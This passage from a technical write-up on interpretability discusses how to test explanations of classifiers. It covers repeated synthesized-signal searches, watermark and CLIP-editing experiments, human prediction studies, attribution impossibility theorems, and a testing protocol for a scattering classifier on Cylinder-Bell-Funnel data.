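The same comparison works for Saito and Weber's later objective, as long as the user includes the penalties and smooths the real signals first so that noise doesn't dominate them. However, the test can only reveal a failed search, because a better solution may exist even if no training signal does better. Even a successful search doesn't show that real signals contain the shape.

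### Repeating the search

The penalties in Saito and Weber's search can change what a user concludes. Suppose a classifier's score is 1.1|x₁| + |x₂|, so both samples matter almost equally, and the search looks for the signal with a score of 2.2 that has the smallest penalty. Leaving signs aside, the results are:

| Penalty | Best signal |
|---|---|
| Sum of absolute values | (2, 0) |
| Energy | (1.10, 1.00) |
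| Difference between neighbours | (1.05, 1.05) |

With the sparsity penalty, the second sample seems irrelevant. With the smoothness penalty, the two samples seem equally important.

A user can therefore repeat the search with several penalties and starting points. If an edge appears in every run, the penalties probably did not create it. If a detail differs between runs that reach the same class probability, the classifier does not determine that detail, so showing several solutions is better than showing one.

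Agreement between runs is weaker evidence if all the runs have something else in common. Saito and Weber start every search from pink noise, which favours low frequencies whatever the penalties are. Some runs should start from other kinds of noise, or from real signals.

### Comparing with a known generating process

On a synthetic task, the user knows how the data were generated and can check whether the explanation agrees. Saito and Weber's explanatory signals do fairly well on this test because they mark most of the jumps and peaks that define the classes.

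This success may not carry over to real data, partly because knowing the answer makes the picture easier to read. Saito and Weber could interpret the unexpected signal for the second triangle class because they knew which triangle that class never contains. An unexpected picture from a sonar echo could be a discovery or a mistake. The generating process also describes the data rather than the classifier, which may use only part of the evidence. A faithful explanation would then differ from the generating process.

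The noise in these tasks is also unusually simple because it is independent at every sample. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) points out that many benchmarks with known answers avoid realistic correlations between the evidence and the background. When such correlations exist, an explanation may mark places that the classifier uses only to cancel noise.

Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on block-shape images with correlated backgrounds. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* reports that attribution methods did not highlight the shapes consistently, and edge detectors that ignore the model sometimes did better. PatternLocal made fewer such errors, but only after extensive tuning against the benchmark's known answers, which a user with real data doesn't have.

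An edge detector is a useful control for a relevance map of a photograph. For a scattering classifier, whose wavelets respond to edges anyway, a better control is a map from the same classifier with its weights shuffled. If the two maps look alike, the original map contains little information about what the classifier learned.

### Watermarks with and without information

*Feature salience* describes a controlled version of the horse pictures with a copyright tag. The researchers prepared three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat pictures and 4,800 dog pictures. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so the watermark was informative. In the second, half the pictures of each animal had it, so it was uninformative. The third had no watermarks. They trained convolutional networks on each version and tested them on all three. The table gives the area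 under the ROC curve, multiplied by 100.

| Watermark in training | Tested with informative watermark | Tested with uninformative watermark | Tested without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Uninformative | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| None | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The networks trained with informative watermarks rely on them, since their performance drops from 92.3 to 79.0 when the watermark stops being informative. A good relevance map should therefore highlight the watermark much more strongly for these networks than for the others.

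The researchers tried five attribution methods, including two forms of layer-wise relevance propagation. They divided the average relevance in the watermark's area by the average over the whole picture. For all three kinds of network, this ratio was around 1 for pictures without a watermark and around 2 for the same pictures with one. Whether a picture had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the watermarks in training were informative explained only 2% or 3%.

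A map that highlights an uninformative watermark can be correct. Watermarks reduced the performance of the networks that had never seen them, so they affected those networks' output. The ratio also uses absolute values, which hide whether the watermark counted for a dog or a cat. But the networks trained with uninformative watermarks perform about equally well with and without them, and their maps still highlight the watermark almost as strongly as the maps of the networks that rely on it.

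The maps also depend on how pixel values encode brightness. When the researchers gave dark pixels high values instead of low ones, the networks performed about as well as before, but with some methods the watermark lowered the relevance of its area instead of raising it.

The two-sample classifier with score 3|x₁ − x₂| shows how this can happen. For the input (2, 0), multiplying the gradient by the input gives the contributions (6, 0). If 0 and 2 swap places on the scale, the same input becomes (0, 2). The score is still 6, but the contributions are now (0, 6), because a sample with value zero always has a contribution of zero under this method.

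### Editing real inputs

An explanation that identifies part of an input predicts what will happen if that part changes. Testing this prediction by editing real inputs gives stronger evidence than a synthesized signal does, because the rest of the input stays realistic. Pasting the copyright tag onto a photograph of a car was such a test.

*On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (Asperti, 2026) shows why a good statistical fit cannot replace such a test. CLIP, a neural network trained on captioned images, converts an image into a list of numbers. AI-generated and human paintings largely separate along the main directions in which these numbers vary, although nobody trained CLIP to tell them apart. To learn what the strongest direction corresponds to in a painting, Asperti predicted each painting's position along it from scattering features, using a linear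 model or a small neural network.

Asperti then used the gradient of this prediction to edit the paintings, limiting the size and roughness of the changes, and ran the edited paintings through CLIP to measure how far they had actually moved. The table gives the results for four orientations and several values of the scale J. R² is the share of the variation between paintings that the model predicts.

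| J | Linear model, R² | Linear model, movement | Neural network, R² | Neural network, movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.016 | 0.54 | 0.020 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.018 | 0.56 | 0.019 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.016 | 0.58 | 0.016 |
| 6 | 0.37 | 0.014 | 0.60 | 0.015 |

The features at J = 6 predict best but move the paintings least. Asperti names J = 4 as the best setting for editing, although the neural network moved the paintings slightly further at J = 3. A likely reason for the mismatch between prediction and editing is that some coarse features vary with whatever CLIP responds to without causing the response. The editing rules could also contribute, since they concentrate the changes around edges and may make coarse features hard to alter.

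Editing with CLIP's own gradient moved the paintings by 0.079 on average, about four times as far as the scattering edits did, so the scattering features capture only part of what CLIP responds to. The effect of the scattering edits varied between paintings by about as much as its average, so some edits probably had no effect or moved the painting the wrong way.

Asperti also found a general weakness of editing tests. In four examples, edits that followed CLIP's own gradient changed paintings' scores by 0.21 to 0.47 with barely visible changes of less than 5% of the brightness range. Such an edit can thus change a score without containing anything a person would accept as an explanation.

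To avoid this, the user should choose an edit that is easy to describe in advance, such as removing the jump at the front of a pulse. A control edit with the same energy but a random shape should change the score less. Linear classifiers on scattering features are easier to test than CLIP because the scattering transform never magnifies differences between signals. An edit can therefore change the classifier's score by at most the size of the edit times the norm of the weight vector.

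### Asking people to predict the model

A picture can pass all these tests and still not help anyone. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how well people understand features inside six image networks. For each feature, participants saw a synthesized image that maximizes it, nine photographs that activate it strongly, and heatmaps of where it responds in those photographs. They then either clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected a response or described the feature in words. The analysis covers about 13,400 answers from 377 people.

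The clicks scored from 71 for DINOv2, a large general-purpose model, to 86 for a network of similar size trained on labelled photographs, on a scale where 50 is chance. People could therefore predict where the features would respond. But because every participant saw the synthesized image together with the photographs and heatmaps, the study does not show how much the synthesized image helped. Confidence was a poor guide to understanding, since participants were most confident about the features of DINOv2, which had the lowest click score.

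Colin and colleagues also found a flaw in an older test, in which people see images that activate a feature strongly or weakly and then choose which of two new images activates it strongly. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images that ranked in the middle by activation, which contain little information about the feature. Participants should then have been right 50% of the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for one network (2,480 trials) and 53.6% for another (1,840 trials), probably because they could rule out the wrong image. In an earlier study, participants had scored 83% for the first network and 80% for the second. Relative to the new baselines, the second network does better, at 26.4 points above baseline compared with 23 for the first.

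Other studies better isolate the effect of synthesized images. In *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), participants see only a grid of synthesized images and predict which of two inputs will activate a unit in the network more strongly. In *VITAL* (2025), participants predict how covering part of an image will change a unit's activity, which is close to an editing test.

A similar experiment would work for synthesized waveforms. Participants would see the waveform for one class and choose which of two new recordings the classifier scores higher for that class. A control group would see a waveform from a classifier trained on shuffled labels. Asking people to name the class, as the HOGgles study did with reconstructions, would be a weaker test because a waveform can look like a bell without helping anyone predict the score.

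### What attribution methods cannot guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on using contributions from methods such as SHAP and integrated gradients to infer how a model behaves when one feature changes near the input, for example whether raising that feature raises the score. No rule based on these contributions is guaranteed to do better than guessing across all the models that the theorem allows. The theorem applies to these methods because they are complete and linear. Complete means that the contributions add up to the difference between the input's score and the baseline's average score. Linear implies that if the score is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each contribution depends only on that feature's own function.

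For example, suppose two models each use a single feature t, with baseline t = 0 and input t = 2. The first model's score is 3t. The second model's score rises from 0 to 9 at t = 1, then falls by 3 per unit. Both scores are 0 at the baseline and 6 at the input, so the contribution of t is 6 in both models, but raising t further increases the first score and decreases the second.

The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values away from the input, and that the model could be any function with the behaviour in question near the input and suitable bends elsewhere. Moderately sized neural networks meet the second condition. In experiments with real data, SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing on two practical tasks. Plain gradients sometimes did better on tabular data but not on images. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then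 running the model many times on changed inputs, which amounts to an editing test.

The theorem does not cover a linear classifier on unprocessed scattering coefficients, because the fixed transform does not allow arbitrary bends. With silence as the baseline, dividing a sample's integrated-gradients contribution by its value gives the correct local slope. This slope is reliable only for small changes, because larger changes can reverse the signs of filtered samples. The guarantee does not hold for a random forest on the same features.

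Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, partly answer such negative results by identifying when explanations are informative, meaning that they rule out some predictions on other inputs that were possible before. If the model could be any differentiable function, any finite number of gradients is uninformative, because a tiny change to the function around each point can produce any gradient there without affecting the other data. Gradients become informative if they are bounded and cannot change arbitrarily fast between inputs, and SHAP values become informative for decision trees of limited depth. The proofs are for tabular data.

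The gradients of a scattering classifier can be discontinuous, so the positive result for gradients does not apply directly. But the fixed transform restricts the possible classifiers in another way. If someone knows the transform but not the weights, the gradient of a class score at one Cylinder-Bell-Funnel signal gives them 128 linear equations for 1,078 weights. These equations rule out most weight vectors but leave many. A user who has the weights knows the function completely and needs a readable description of it, which is a different problem from the one Günther and colleagues study.

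Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of correlated features can be at once faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning that it ranks every pair. They assume that training can produce equally good models that rank the features in opposite orders, so a ranking faithful to each model has to change between them. The lasso is the extreme case because it can drop one of two correlated features entirely. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the importances over at least 25 retrained models and accepting ties.

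A synthesized signal could be more stable than a ranking of scattering paths, because neighbouring paths respond to similar waveforms. A user can check this by retraining the classifier on random subsets of the data and synthesizing a signal each time.

### A protocol for the shifted Cylinder-Bell-Funnel classifier

The classifier's low accuracy on the shifted task (71.2%) could explain an unclear synthesized bell or funnel, but not an unclear cylinder. The classifier separates cylinders from the other two classes with 96.8% accuracy. It is weak at telling bells from funnels, where its accuracy is 60.3% and guessing would give 50%.

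The following protocol treats the two comparisons separately:

1. Generate 1,000 new signals per class and measure the accuracy for cylinders against the rest and for bells against funnels.
2. Compute the features of a noiseless cylinder and search for a signal that matches them. If the features match but the result does not look like a cylinder, even upside down, the transform has lost the shape. If the features do not match, the search has failed.
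3. Synthesize signals for both comparisons from about 20 starting points, with several settings of the penalties. Shift and flip the results to line them up before comparing them, because the same shape can appear at different times or upside down.
4. Check whether any smoothed training signal achieves a better objective than the synthesized ones.
5. Generate matched signals that have the same start, length, height, noise and shift but belong to different classes. Record how often replacing a bell with its matching funnel lowers the bell's score relative to the funnel's. Do the same for cylinders and the other classes.
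6. Edit new signals as the synthesized signal suggests, for example by sharpening one end of the pulse, and compare the effect with that of a control edit of equal energy.

We can use the matched signals to tell a weak classifier from a failed explanation, because they test the classifier without using the explanation. If the classifier cannot distinguish bells from funnels, swapping them will lower the relative score in little more than half of the pairs. If the scores of both classes are normally distributed with equal spread, an accuracy of 60.3% means roughly that a random bell outscores a random funnel 64% of the time. The percentage may be higher for matched pairs, since the two signals in each pair have the same noise.

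| Matched signals change the score as expected | Suggested edit has more effect than the control | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely | No | The classifier is weak, and there may be no clear shape to find |
| Rarely | Yes | The explanation is right about a classifier that uses poor evidence |
| Reliably | No | The explanation has failed |
| Reliably | Yes | The edit supports the explanation |

For bells and funnels, the 60.3% accuracy suggests that the matched signals will often fail to change the score as expected. For cylinders, they should change it reliably, so if the edit based on the cylinder's synthesized signal has no more effect than the control, the explanation is at fault, not the classifier.
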